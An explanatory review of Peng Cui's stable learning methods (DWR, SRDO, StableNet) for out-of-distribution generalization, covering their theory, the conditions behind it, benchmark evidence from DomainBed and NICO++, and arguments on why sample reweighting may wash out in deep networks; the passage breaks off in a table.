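# Peng Cui's stable learning: the criticisms, the replies and the evidence on out-of-distribution generalization

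## What does stable learning promise, and under what conditions?

Stable learning is a family of machine-learning methods that Peng Cui's group at Tsinghua University in Beijing has been developing since 2018. The methods weight training examples unequally so that a model relies on features whose relationship to the outcome holds when the data change. The aim is a model that predicts about equally well in settings absent from the training data, such as a hospital that contributed no patients.

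Most supervised learning works by empirical risk minimization (ERM), or ordinary training. Given examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, where $x_i$ holds the inputs and $y_i$ the answer, ERM picks the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average error

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i),$$

where $\ell$ measures how far a prediction lies from the answer. The recipe is sound as long as later data come from the same distribution as the training data. When they do not, there is a distribution shift, and the trouble with ERM is its greed. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, a survey from Cui's group, point out that ERM takes in every correlation that lowers the average training error, although some of those correlations vanish or reverse in new data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization means performing well despite such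 a shift, with no knowledge during training of what the new distribution will be.

Two kinds of shift matter here. Under covariate shift, the distribution $P(X)$ of the inputs changes, but the distribution $P(Y|X)$ of the answer given the inputs stays the same. For example, a second hospital may admit older patients, but a patient of a given age with given symptoms has the same risk as at the first hospital. Under concept shift, $P(Y|X)$ itself changes, for instance because doctors have adopted a new definition of the disease.

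A domain, or environment, is a subset of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as one hospital or one picture style. Many OOD methods compare several labelled domains and look for what stays constant across them. Stable learning instead trains on data from a single environment, without domain labels or access to the test data. Its success is measured by the average error across test environments and by how much the error varies between them.

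Stable learning has its roots in causal inference. Researchers usually bring causality into machine learning to help with interventions and decisions. In 2022, Cui and Susan Athey, an economist at Stanford University, argued that it can also improve plain prediction, where users care about stability, explainability and fairness. In practice, stable learning borrows a technique called covariate balancing. To estimate the effect of a drug from hospital records, a statistician reweights the patients so that those who took it resemble those who didn't in every other respect. The first papers from Cui's group, in 2018, treated each feature in turn as if it were the drug and searched for one set of weights that balanced them all. These methods handled only features and outcomes with two values.

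### Weights that make the features independent

*Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides the features into two groups. Stable features $S$ affect the answer $Y$ in the same way in every environment. Unstable features $V$ have no effect on $Y$, but may correlate with $S$ or $Y$ in ways that differ between environments. Such a correlation, which holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere, is called spurious. Formally, $\mathbb{E}[Y|S,V]=\mathbb{E}[Y|S]$ in every environment, so once the stable features are known, the unstable ones do not improve the best guess of $Y$.

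The analyst does not know which features belong to $S$ and which to $V$, so cannot simply delete $V$. In *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2021) propose what they call a conservative solution. They make all the features independent of one another, which also removes the link between $S$ and $V$.

For example, suppose we have 100 pictures, half of dogs and half of cats. Half the pictures show grass and half show an indoor scene, with most dogs on grass and most cats indoors. Let $S$ be the shape of the animal and $V$ the background. The weight for each picture is $P(S)P(V)/P(S,V)$, the frequency its combination would have if shape and background were independent, divided by the frequency it actually has. The numerator is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for every picture.

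| Combination | Pictures | $P(S,V)$ | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 40 | 0.4 | 0.625 | 25 |
| Dog indoors | 10 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Cat on grass | 10 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Cat indoors | 40 | 0.4 | 0.625 | 25 |

Before weighting, a model that predicts "dog" when it detects grass and "cat" otherwise is right 80% of the time. If the proportions reverse in the test data, its accuracy falls to 20%. After weighting, dogs and cats are equally common on grass, so the background no longer helps to predict the label, while the shape helps as much as before. Swapping $S$ and $V$ in the formula leaves the weights unchanged, so nobody has to specify which feature is stable. The formula doesn't use the labels either.

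Kuang and colleagues argue that a model uses the background, even though the shape suffices, because the model is misspecified, meaning that it has the wrong form. Suppose the true outcome is $S\beta_S+g(S)$ plus noise, where $g(S)$ is non-linear, and the analyst fits a linear model that omits $g(S)$. If $V$ correlates with $g(S)$, it serves as a proxy for the omitted part, and least squares gives $V$ a nonzero coefficient, although the correct value is zero. This proxy improves predictions as long as the correlation lasts. Stable learning deliberately gives up that improvement to protect against changes in the correlation.

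### The linear methods: DWR and SRDO

One can read the weights off a table when there are four cells, but the joint frequency $P(X_1,\dots,X_{10})$ of ten continuous features is hard to estimate. The group's two main linear algorithms handle this difficulty differently.

Decorrelated Weighting Regression (DWR), the method of Kuang and colleagues, goes after covariance, the standard measure of linear association between two variables. It searches for weights $w$ that minimise

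$$\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,X_j;w)^2,$$

the sum of squared weighted covariances over all pairs of features, and fits a weighted linear regression at the same time. In the picture example, with dog and grass coded as +1 and cat and indoors as −1, the covariance is 0.6 before weighting and 0 afterwards. Many sets of weights can reach zero, so DWR adds a penalty that favours the more even ones.

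The experiments show a trade-off between accuracy in familiar environments and stability across different ones. Kuang and colleagues simulated 2,000 examples with ten features and selected the sample so that one unstable feature was correlated with the outcome. The total error in the coefficients of the unstable features was 0.332 with ordinary least squares and 0.077 with DWR. DWR reduced the average error across test environments only from 0.514 to 0.473, but it reduced the spread of that error from 0.090 to 0.012. It did worse than least squares in environments where the spurious correlation resembled the one in training. Kuang and colleagues found the same pattern in real data when they trained models to predict particulate pollution from the weather in one American state and tested them on ten. DWR did worse than the standard methods in states whose weather resembled the training state's,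 and overtook them as the difference grew.

In *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019) propose a similar method to address a different problem, collinearity, in which some features are nearly linear combinations of others. They show that if the linear model is wrong by at most $\delta$ at any point, the error in the estimated coefficients can still be as large as $2\delta/\gamma+\delta$, where $\gamma^2$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. Strong collinearity makes $\gamma$ close to zero, so a slight flaw in the model can produce an arbitrarily large error in the coefficients, even with infinite data.

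Their remedy, the Sample Reweighted Decorrelation Operator (SRDO), estimates the ratio in the picture example directly. It builds an artificial dataset by drawing each feature separately and at random from its own column, which removes every link between columns. It then trains a classifier to tell artificial rows from real ones. The weight of a real row is the classifier's odds that the row is artificial. For the pictures, drawing shape and background separately yields about 25 dogs on grass where the real data have 40, so the odds are 25/40 = 0.625, as in the table. Because the classifier can be non-linear, SRDO can also weaken dependence that covariance misses. In both methods, uneven weights make the estimates noisier.

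### StableNet

Images have no predefined features, so a deep network computes its own, and these depend on each other in ways that covariance captures poorly. StableNet, developed by Zhang and colleagues, extends the weighting idea to this setting. It splits the network into a part $f$ that turns an image into a list of numbers, the representation, and a part $g$ that turns the representation into a label.

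StableNet first measures the dependence between two of those numbers, $A$ and $B$. Covariance alone can miss it. If $A$ is symmetric around zero and $B=A^2$, their covariance is zero although $A$ determines $B$. StableNet therefore passes each number through several random Fourier features, functions of the form $\sqrt{2}\cos(\omega x+\phi)$ with $\omega$ drawn from a normal distribution and $\phi$ drawn uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$. It then sums the squared covariances between the transformed versions of $A$ and those of $B$. A non-linear link between $A$ and $B$ tends to show up as a linear link between some of their cosines, so a sum near zero is evidence of independence. Zhang and colleagues use five random functions per feature, which they consider sufficient. An established kernel test of independence could also be used, but the computation it requires grows too fast for large datasets.

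Training then alternates between two updates, starting with a weight of 1 for every picture:

1. Hold the weights fixed and train $f$ and $g$ on the weighted prediction error.
2. Hold the network fixed, recompute the representations, and adjust the weights to minimise the dependence measure summed over all pairs of features.

Training on small batches poses another difficulty, because a correlation such as that between dogs and grass is a property of the whole dataset. StableNet therefore saves a few groups of features and sample weights, and joins them to the current batch before adjusting that batch's weights. It then updates each saved group by a running average, $Z'_G=\alpha Z_G+(1-\alpha)Z_L$, where $Z_G$ holds the saved features and $Z_L$ those of the current batch. The groups use different values of $\alpha$, and those with larger values retain older batches for longer. Each saved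 row blends several pictures, so the saved groups represent the dataset only roughly, but Zhang and colleagues found noticeably more variable results without them. The sample weights are used only during training, and the trained network classifies new pictures in the usual way.

Zhang and colleagues reported gains over a plain network on four image datasets. When they took out the random Fourier features, their method could remove only linear correlation and did worse, which suggests that non-linear dependence between learned features is common in images.

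### The theory

By then the group had encouraging experiments but no general explanation of why independence should lead a model to the right features. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave one in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*. They treated the weighting methods as a form of feature selection, which fits a weighted linear regression and discards every feature with a coefficient of zero, and examined which features remain.

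The target is the minimal stable variable set. A set of features $S$ is stable if

$$\mathbb{E}[Y|S]=\mathbb{E}[Y|X],$$

that is, if the best guess of $Y$ from $S$ alone equals the best guess from all the features. It is minimal if no smaller set inside it has the same property. Xu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, exactly one such minimal set exists and that it is the smallest set that still allows the best possible prediction on the test data.

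The full set of features $X$ also trivially satisfies the equation. So under pure covariate shift, a learner that could estimate $\mathbb{E}[Y|X]$ perfectly for every input would not need to select features. Dropping $V$ helps learners that have the wrong functional form or too little data, which in practice includes nearly all learners, to varying degrees.

Under Theorem 5.1, with infinite data and any weights that make the features independent with mean zero, a weighted linear regression gives every feature outside the minimal stable set a coefficient of exactly zero. Independent features are uncorrelated, so the coefficient of an unstable feature $V_i$ depends only on the weighted average of $V_iY$. Because the weights depend on $X$ alone, we can replace $Y$ in that average with its mean given $X$, which is a function $h(S)$ of the stable features. Since $V_i$ is independent of $S$ after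 weighting, the average of $V_ih(S)$ is the average of $V_i$, which is zero, times the average of $h(S)$. This holds even if $h$ is nonlinear, so a linear regression can reject the unstable features even when the true relationship is curved.

The result is weaker for the features that should be kept. Theorem 5.2 shows that, for each feature in the minimal stable set, there are suitable weights that give it a non-zero coefficient, but it does not guarantee that an algorithm will find such weights. For example, if the outcome depends on a feature only through its square, and the weighted feature is symmetric around zero, the linear coefficient is zero and the method discards a feature that matters. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this type of failure and call it very rare.

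Theorem 5.3 drops the assumptions of infinite data and perfect weights. If the features, the weights and the error of the linear model are all bounded, and the noise is well behaved, then with high probability the squared error in the coefficients stays below the sum of two main parts. One part shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of examples $n$ grows. The other depends on how far the estimated weights are from the ideal ones, and more data reduces it only by improving the weights.

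Xu and colleagues then tested the theory on synthetic data with ten features, five of them stable. They made the outcome depend on the stable features through a polynomial or a small neural network, and selected the sample so that two unstable features correlated with the outcome. Each method ranked the features using 10,000 examples. They then trained a new neural network on each method's top five features and tested it in ten environments, half of them with the spurious correlation reversed. DWR and SRDO recovered the stable features better than eight standard selection methods, including the lasso and random forests, and had the lowest and steadiest errors. SRDO beat DWR in most settings, and DWR failed to find the right set when the outcome came from a neural network and the spurious correlation was strong. In a separate check that varied how many features were kept from SRDO's ranking,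 five gave the best test results. The experiment is a fair test of the theorems, but it favors the methods because the data met the theory's assumptions by design and every method was given the correct number of features to keep.

### The conditions

The guarantees rest on four conditions, and the dogs and cats show what each rules out.

The shift must be purely a covariate shift. This includes a test set with more dogs indoors, but not one whose labellers count wolves as dogs. How often real shifts meet this condition is disputed. The training and test data must also have the same support, meaning that the same combinations of features are possible in both. A dog on snow falls outside the guarantee if the training data could never have contained snow.

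Strictly positive density means that every combination of feature values must have some chance of occurring in the training data; it is an assumption about those data alone. If all 50 dogs stood on grass and all 50 cats sat indoors, the weight for a dog indoors would have zero in its denominator, and there would be no such pictures to reweight. Weighting can therefore correct a strong spurious correlation but not a perfect one. Xu and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that data always contain some uncertainty. This is reasonable in principle, but a combination with a tiny probability may never appear in a finite sample.

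The remaining condition is good weights, which Cui's group acknowledges are hard to learn. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (2022) reports that the ideal weights can hardly be learned from a finite sample, and that DWR works poorly unless examples greatly outnumber features. *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that both DWR and SRDO need an enormous sample to work. The problem was already visible in the early simulations of Kuang and colleagues. With 2,000 examples and ten features, DWR cut the error on the unstable coefficients from 0.243 to 0.052. With forty features, still few for a deep network, it cut the error only from 0.661 to 0.606. That run had the same number of examples but a somewhat stronger spurious correlation, and DWR's predictions still varied less across environments than those of least squares.

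StableNet also lies outside the theory for other reasons. The theorems cover weighted least squares on features given in advance, whereas StableNet learns its features during training. Nothing guarantees that one number in its representation stands for the animal and another for the background, and if a single number mixes them, no weighting of the pictures will separate them. StableNet's objective targets independence between pairs of features, but the theorems require all the features to be jointly independent, which is a stronger condition. The definition of the minimal stable set also uses an average answer $\mathbb{E}[Y|X]$, which makes sense for a quantity or a yes-or-no label but not for a choice among several categories. Xu and colleagues left such multi-class problems to future work, while Zhang and colleagues tested StableNet on datasets with five to nineteen categories. In 2025,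 Yu and colleagues still described the extension of stable learning to deep networks as empirical.

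## Do specialised methods beat ordinary training in a fair comparison?

No theorem covers StableNet, so the case for it rests on experiments, and in 2020 such experiments were hard to compare. Domain generalization means training on several domains to perform well on an unseen one. New methods for it appeared every year, and each paper used its own datasets, networks and tuning. A gain over ERM could come from the method, a bigger network or more thorough tuning.

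### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tried to remove those differences. They used their testbed, DomainBed, to run nine algorithms, including ERM, on seven image datasets. One dataset, PACS, shows seven kinds of object in four domains: photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. For each dataset, they trained on all domains but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every domain. They gave each algorithm 20 random draws of its settings, such as the learning rate. They ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

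Someone still has to choose among the 20 draws, a step called model selection. In ordinary machine learning this is easy, because one can hold back some data that resemble the test data. Here such data don't exist by definition, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules:

- Training-domain validation holds back a fifth of each training domain and picks the network that does best on it.
- Leave-one-domain-out holds back each training domain in turn and picks the settings with the best average accuracy on the domains held back.
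- Oracle selection picks the network that does best on data from the test domain. They do not consider this a valid way to benchmark, since it uses information that nobody would have in practice.

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 66.0 | CORAL, 67.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 62.9 | MMD, 64.7 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.2 | MMD, 69.4 |

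The figures are average accuracies in per cent. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the best-known invariance method, looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. CORAL and MMD are meant to make the features follow the same distribution in every domain. No method beat ERM by a full percentage point under any of the rules.

Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in two colours, is one large exception to the averages. In two of its domains the colour predicts the label better than the shape does, and in the third the link is reversed. Under oracle selection IRM reached 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. Under training-domain validation they were almost level, at 51.8% and 52.0%. A network that relies on colour does very well on held-back data from the domains where colour works, so training-domain validation tends to select it. IRM had produced better networks,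 but finding them required test data.

The version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published at ICLR in 2021 covers 14 algorithms and 58,000 trained models. The results barely changed. Under training-domain validation, ERM averaged 66.6, CORAL 67.5 and IRM 65.4, and no improvement over ERM was statistically significant. With oracle selection, IRM still beat ERM on Colored MNIST, 67.7 to 57.8. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeat that no method beats ERM by more than one point under any selection rule, but their own results contradict this, since CORAL averaged 65.0 and ERM 63.2 under leave-one-domain-out validation.

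The size of the network mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Switching from ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, to the 50-layer ResNet-50 raised ERM's average by 3.7 points on the five datasets of natural images and drawings.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz claimed only that substantial gains over ERM were hard to get on these datasets, not that other methods cannot beat it, and they left readers to judge how relevant the datasets are. They also noted that most of the other methods become something like ERM under certain settings, for instance when a penalty is set to zero. The near-ties are therefore partly a product of the design, because a method will score like ERM if the selection rule picks settings close to ERM, even if other settings might give better results.

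### StableNet's own results

DomainBed predates StableNet and provides only indirect evidence about it. It also doesn't test the setting StableNet is meant for, in which one domain dominates the training data and the domains are unlabelled. Zhang and colleagues tested that setting in 2021, using ResNet-18.

| Test | Plain ResNet-18 | StableNet |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, domains of similar size | 79.90 | 84.69 |
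| VLCS, domains of similar size | 72.48 | 77.65 |
| PACS, domains in ratio 5:1:1 | 72.93 | 79.66 |
| VLCS, domains in ratio 5:1:1 | 61.54 | 67.99 |
| NICO, unbalanced, dominant domain differs by class | 51.71 | 59.76 |

VLCS combines photos from four older collections, and NICO is the group's own set of objects photographed in different contexts, such as on grass or in water. StableNet gained roughly five to eight points on every test, whereas no method in DomainBed beat ERM by as much as two points on average. But RSC, which suppresses the most predictive features during training, scored higher than StableNet on balanced PACS, reaching 85.15.

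DomainBed's ERM scored 85.7% on PACS, higher than StableNet, but it used ResNet-50, so the two figures aren't comparable. A better check is the ResNet-18 run in the 2021 version of DomainBed, where ERM reached 79.1% to 79.6% on PACS, depending on whether the training images were randomly altered. Zhang and colleagues reported about the same for their plain network, so their PACS baseline looks fair. On VLCS, however, DomainBed's ResNet-18 reached 75.8%, over three points more than Zhang and colleagues' baseline. Measured against that figure, StableNet's gain on VLCS shrinks from about five points to about two, though this correction is rough because the training protocols differ.

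For PACS, Zhang and colleagues took the rivals' scores from the original papers. Such scores can drop when other researchers run the method. RSC's published score with ResNet-50 was 87.8, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got 85.2, slightly below ERM, when they ran it themselves. StableNet might also lose some of its advantage if others ran it.

An experiment with MNIST-M, in which digits appear over photographic backgrounds, is more persuasive than any single score. Zhang and colleagues gave each digit a dominant background in training, then paired that background with a different digit in the test data. With random backgrounds, StableNet led a plain network by only 0.4 points (97.35 against 96.93). When the dominant background covered 95% of a digit's training pictures, it led by more than nine points (75.46 against 66.11). StableNet therefore helped most where the spurious correlation was strongest,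 as expected of a method that works by removing such correlations.

There appears to be no published run of StableNet by an independent group under DomainBed's conditions. The later results come from Cui's own laboratory.

### The reply: NICO++

The group's answer to DomainBed was that the datasets were at fault. *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) presented a larger collection of more than 200,000 photos in 80 categories. Ten contexts, such as grass, water or dim light, are common to all categories, and each category has ten more of its own. A researcher can therefore train on six contexts and test the same network on four others, whereas researchers using PACS usually test on one.

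They also offered a mathematical argument. For any model, they prove that

$$\text{test error}\;\geq\; M_{\text{cpt}}-M_{\text{cov}}-\text{training error}.$$

$M_{\text{cpt}}$ measures concept shift, the rate at which the labelling rules of the training and test domains disagree. $M_{\text{cov}}$ measures covariate shift, the distance between the training and test inputs. If concept shift is large, every method must fail, so a benchmark can't separate good methods from bad ones. The estimated $M_{\text{cpt}}$ was 0.19 for NICO++ and between 0.45 and 0.61 for five older datasets.

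The theorem is sound, but the estimates are doubtful. For PACS they were 0.537 for concept shift and 0.325 for covariate shift. If these figures were correct, a model that fits the training data perfectly could classify at most 79% of test pictures correctly, yet DomainBed's ERM classified 85.7% correctly, though with a different split of the domains. The error probably comes from how the labelling rules were estimated. Zhang, He and colleagues trained one network on each side of the split and compared their answers. If a network trained on photos mistakes a sketched dog for a horse, this counts as concept shift, although everyone agrees that the sketch shows a dog. The measure therefore partly reflects the failure to generalise that a better method is meant to fix.

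The experiments on NICO++ are more useful because they include StableNet, now with ResNet-50. With six training contexts and four test contexts, its average accuracy was 78.84% against 77.62% for ERM on one split, and 80.15% against 79.08% on another. It ranked fifth and third among 16 methods, while IRM came last both times, about nine points behind ERM. StableNet's gain of just over one point is much smaller than the gains reported in 2021. StableNet is also meant to perform evenly across contexts, but the results on this were mixed. The standard deviation of its accuracy across test contexts was lower than ERM's on the first split (2.18 against 3.05) but higher on the second (2.27 against 1.61), where it was the highest of all the methods.

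StableNet did better in a second experiment, where the dominant contexts differed between categories. In one version, a context that was common for one category in training could appear with another category in the test data, so relying on it would reduce accuracy. StableNet scored 77.37, ERM scored 74.19, and the other nine methods also scored below StableNet. The other version ruled out such misleading links, and StableNet's lead almost vanished (78.19 against 78.01). These results agree with the MNIST-M experiment, but they come from real photos and a larger network. They are the best evidence that StableNet works as intended, though they come from its designers.

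### Does pretraining give the answers away?

Cui's group took its criticism of DomainBed further in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2024. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that the standard protocol lets information about the test domain leak into training. Apart from those on the two digit datasets, every DomainBed experiment starts from a network already trained to classify ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photos. If the test domain also consists of photos, it isn't really unseen.

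One experiment compared two ways of using a pretrained network. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole network to the training domains, while linear probing adjusts only the last layer, so the network learns far less from those domains. If good test results came from generalising across the training domains, fine-tuning should do better. On OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects in four styles, linear probing scored 67.9% and fine-tuning 65.5%. On PACS, the result depended on how closely the hidden domain resembled ImageNet. Linear probing was about level with fine-tuning on photos (97.7% against 97.4%) but much worse on sketches (45.9% against 77.1%).

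The advantage disappeared when Yu, Zhang and colleagues switched to MoCo-v2, which pretrains on the ImageNet pictures without their labels. Linear probing on OfficeHome then reached 43.4% and fine-tuning 57.3%. They conclude that comparisons should use such self-supervised pretraining or no pretraining.

The evidence shows convincingly that pretraining accounts for much of the accuracy in these benchmarks. It is less clear that this should be called a leak. Fine-tuning can damage good features, as the paper mentions, and that alone could explain the probe's better result. MoCo-v2 was also trained on the same photos, so using it removes the labels but not the resemblance to the test data. And an engineer who wants a working classifier has every reason to start from the best pretrained network available. But the objection matters here, because the question is whether an *algorithm* extracts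 something general from several domains.

They also worry about oracle selection, where researchers tune on the test domain. Researchers can do this without admitting it, for instance by narrowing the range of settings beforehand. Yu, Zhang and colleagues show that oracle selection helps less when one network must serve several test domains. On one half of NICO++, choosing settings with test data gained 1.26 points with one test domain and 0.72 with three.

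They then reran ten algorithms on five datasets. The table gives average accuracy for six of the algorithms under the old protocol and two new ones. The second new protocol uses a vision transformer, a newer type of network.

| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | Transformer, MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 72.9 | 69.0 | 73.8 |
| CORAL | 70.9 | 67.8 | 71.9 |
| RSC | 69.0 | 67.9 | 72.0 |
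| ERM | 69.6 | 65.7 | 71.8 |
| IRM | 67.5 | 65.5 | 71.6 |
| GroupDRO | 67.6 | 64.9 | 71.3 |

SWAD beat ordinary training by 3.3 points both under the old protocol and with MoCo-v2. It trains the network in the ordinary way but averages the parameters over many training steps, which tends to land in a flat region where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the error. It does not reweight examples or look for invariant features. GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the domains with the largest errors, finished last with MoCo-v2. We can infer little about StableNet from that result, because StableNet chooses its weights on a different principle. Cui's group changed the evaluation protocol but did not include StableNet among the ten algorithms.

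Small differences in the table mean little, because the new protocol trained 12 networks for each combination of algorithm and test domain, whereas DomainBed trained 60. With the transformer, every method except SWAD and MMD came within 0.6 points of ERM. Specialised algorithms seem to help less when the pretrained network is better, although this transformer is small by 2026 standards.

### Why ordinary training does so well

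A recent explanation looks to the training data. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that ERM finds stable features by itself when the training domains differ enough. Suppose the answer is $y=\gamma z_1+\varepsilon_1$, where $z_1$ is a true cause and the noise $\varepsilon_1$ has variance $b$. A spurious feature $z_2=y+\varepsilon_2$ merely copies the answer with noise of variance $c$. Least squares then gives the two features the weights

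$$\gamma\,\frac{c}{b+c}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{b}{b+c}.$$

If the copy is very noisy, $c$ is much larger than $b$, and ERM gives the copy almost no weight. Zheng and Teng reason that when $c$ varies widely between domains, it will be large in many of them. But in the formula, the weight depends on how noisy the copy is, not on how much the domains differ, so ERM would give just as little weight to a copy with the same high noise in every domain.

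They also varied the training domains of Colored MNIST. When colour contradicted the label in 10% of one training domain and 20% of the other, ERM got 28.3% in an unseen domain where it did so in 90%. When they raised the 20% to 50%, so that colour was useless in the second domain, ERM got 49.5% and ERM++, an improved version of ordinary training, got 49.3%. IRM, the invariance method, went from 15.2% to 57.4%, so it beat ERM in the unseen domain once the training domains were different enough. ERM still had the better average over all three domains, 64.0% against 62.1%, but two of those were the training domains. All their experiments use synthetic data, so they cannot show that the same thing happens on PACS.

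Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, blame the test data instead. Across many models, accuracy on familiar data often predicts accuracy on shifted data almost linearly, which is called "accuracy on the line". They argue that a benchmark with this pattern can't show whether removing spurious features helps. In the dogs and cats example, if the share of dogs on grass falls from 80% in training to 75% in the test data, the background is still a useful clue, and a model that ignores it loses accuracy. Only a large change, such as a reversal, makes the clue harmful. Then the models that rely on it most do best on familiar data and worst on new data, so the pattern no longer holds. Most popular benchmarks show a strong positive line, so it's not surprising that ERM does well on them.

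This fits the results above fairly well. Colored MNIST is the only DomainBed dataset designed to include a reversal, and the only one where IRM won by a wide margin. StableNet's lead on NICO++ was three points when contexts could mislead the model and almost nothing otherwise. On this reading, DomainBed doesn't show that stable learning fails, because it hardly tests the problem stable learning addresses. The same argument makes StableNet's own scores on PACS and VLCS weaker evidence that it works. It also lets ERM's defenders reasonably reply that most users have little to gain from removing spurious features if natural datasets rarely contain shifts where relying on those features hurts accuracy.

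## Do reweighting and invariance methods still work in deep networks?

Even when relying on the background hurts accuracy after a shift, sample weights help only if they change what the model learns, and with a flexible enough model they may change nothing. In the dogs and cats example, suppose the model stores the average label for each of the four combinations of shape and background. Dogs on grass and dogs indoors both get the label "dog", however common each group is. Giving every indoor dog a weight of 2.5 doesn't change that group's average label. The same is true of any model that can learn $\mathbb{E}[Y|X]$ exactly, because the weights depend only on $X$.

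Cui's group accepts this, but He, Shen and colleagues reply in *Covariate-Shift Generalization via Random Sample Weighting* (2023) that real models are usually misspecified. The group's simulations have to make the model misspecified, because an adequate one could find the stable features without any weights. In *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence*, a network with 100 hidden units generates the data and one with only 10 has to fit them.

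That reply is convincing for linear regression but weaker for deep networks, which are complex enough to tell dogs from cats. The remaining problem is the shortage of data. If the training set contains few dogs indoors, many different networks fit it perfectly but disagree about new pictures. Sample weights would still be useful if they steered training towards the networks that rely on shape.

### Why the weights can wash out

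In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove that, under certain conditions, generalized reweighting methods do no better than standard training by empirical risk minimization (ERM). The proof concerns overparameterised models, which have more adjustable parameters than training examples and can fit every example exactly.

A small example contains the main idea. A linear model with three parameters, all starting at zero, has to output 1 for the input (1, 0, 1) and 0 for the input (0, 1, 1). Infinitely many parameter vectors do this, (1, 0, 0) among them. Gradient descent updates the parameters by

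$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\sum_i q_i\,(\theta\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $q_i$ the weight of example $i$. Each step adds some multiple of each input, so the parameters always have the form $a(1,0,1)+b(0,1,1)$. The weights affect how fast $a$ and $b$ change, but only $a=2/3$ and $b=-1/3$ fit both examples. With a small enough step size, training therefore ends at (2/3, −1/3, 1/3) whether the weights are 50:50 or 99:1.

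A model that can output only a single constant $c$ for both examples must trade off their errors. If the first has weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, the weighted squared error is $w(c-1)^2+(1-w)c^2$, and the best constant is $c=w$, so the prediction depends directly on the weights. Weighted linear regression on a few features and thousands of examples involves the same kind of trade-off. An overparameterised model does not, because it can fit every training example exactly.

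For linear models with squared error, Zhai and colleagues show that any scheme for weighting the training examples, even one that changes the weights during training, ends at the same parameters as ERM, provided the inputs are linearly independent and the training error reaches zero. They extend this result to very wide, fully connected networks, provided the example weights settle at positive values. As the width $d$ grows, the gap between the final predictions of the reweighted network and the ERM network shrinks at least as fast as $d^{-1/4}$.

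Classification needs a different argument because the usual loss keeps falling as the parameters grow and never reaches a minimum. Linear classifiers still end up with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes, whatever positive weights are used. For wide networks, the proof requires an L2 penalty on how far the parameters move from their starting values.

Weights can still affect the trained model under some conditions. A weight of exactly zero deletes an example, and without its second example the small model ends at (1/2, 0, 1/2). A strong L2 penalty also makes the weights matter. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the small model's output for the first example is 0.63 if that example carries 90% of the weight and 0.14 if it carries 10%. With a coefficient of 0.001, the outputs are 0.999 and 0.993. For squared error, Zhai and colleagues prove that if a wide network's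 training error stays below $\varepsilon$ despite the penalty, its predictions differ from those of ERM by an amount of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The penalty therefore makes a real difference only when it is strong enough to spoil the fit to the training data. Stopping training early can also let the weights matter, since the proofs describe where training ends. Zhai and colleagues grant that early stopping has helped on some easy tasks, but say it has brought no significant gain over ERM in real applications.

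The theory followed an experiment by Byrd and Lipton (2018), reported in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small photos, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many pictures the network called dogs. After 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, they had no clear relation to that number. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test pictures on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. The first figure is steadier because it compares majority votes of nine networks each. The effect of weighting also faded in BERT, a language model trained to recognise paraphrases.

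An L2 penalty and batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals within each batch, restored part of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton find the partial recovery awkward because the weights' influence then depends on a setting chosen for other reasons. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal account of why the effect fades, which also covers weights learned along with the model.

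### Does this apply to StableNet?

Neither Zhai and colleagues nor Byrd and Lipton tested StableNet, so the answer has to be inferred from how Zhang and colleagues trained it.

| Condition for the weights to wash out | StableNet |
|---|---|
| Weights settle at positive values | It learns new weights for every batch, and nothing forces them to settle |
| Very wide, fully connected network | ResNet-18, a convolutional network of ordinary width |
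| Training continues until the error is near zero | 30 epochs on PACS and VLCS, 60 on NICO |
| Little or no regularisation | Weight decay of 0.0005, a mild form of L2 penalty, and batch normalisation |

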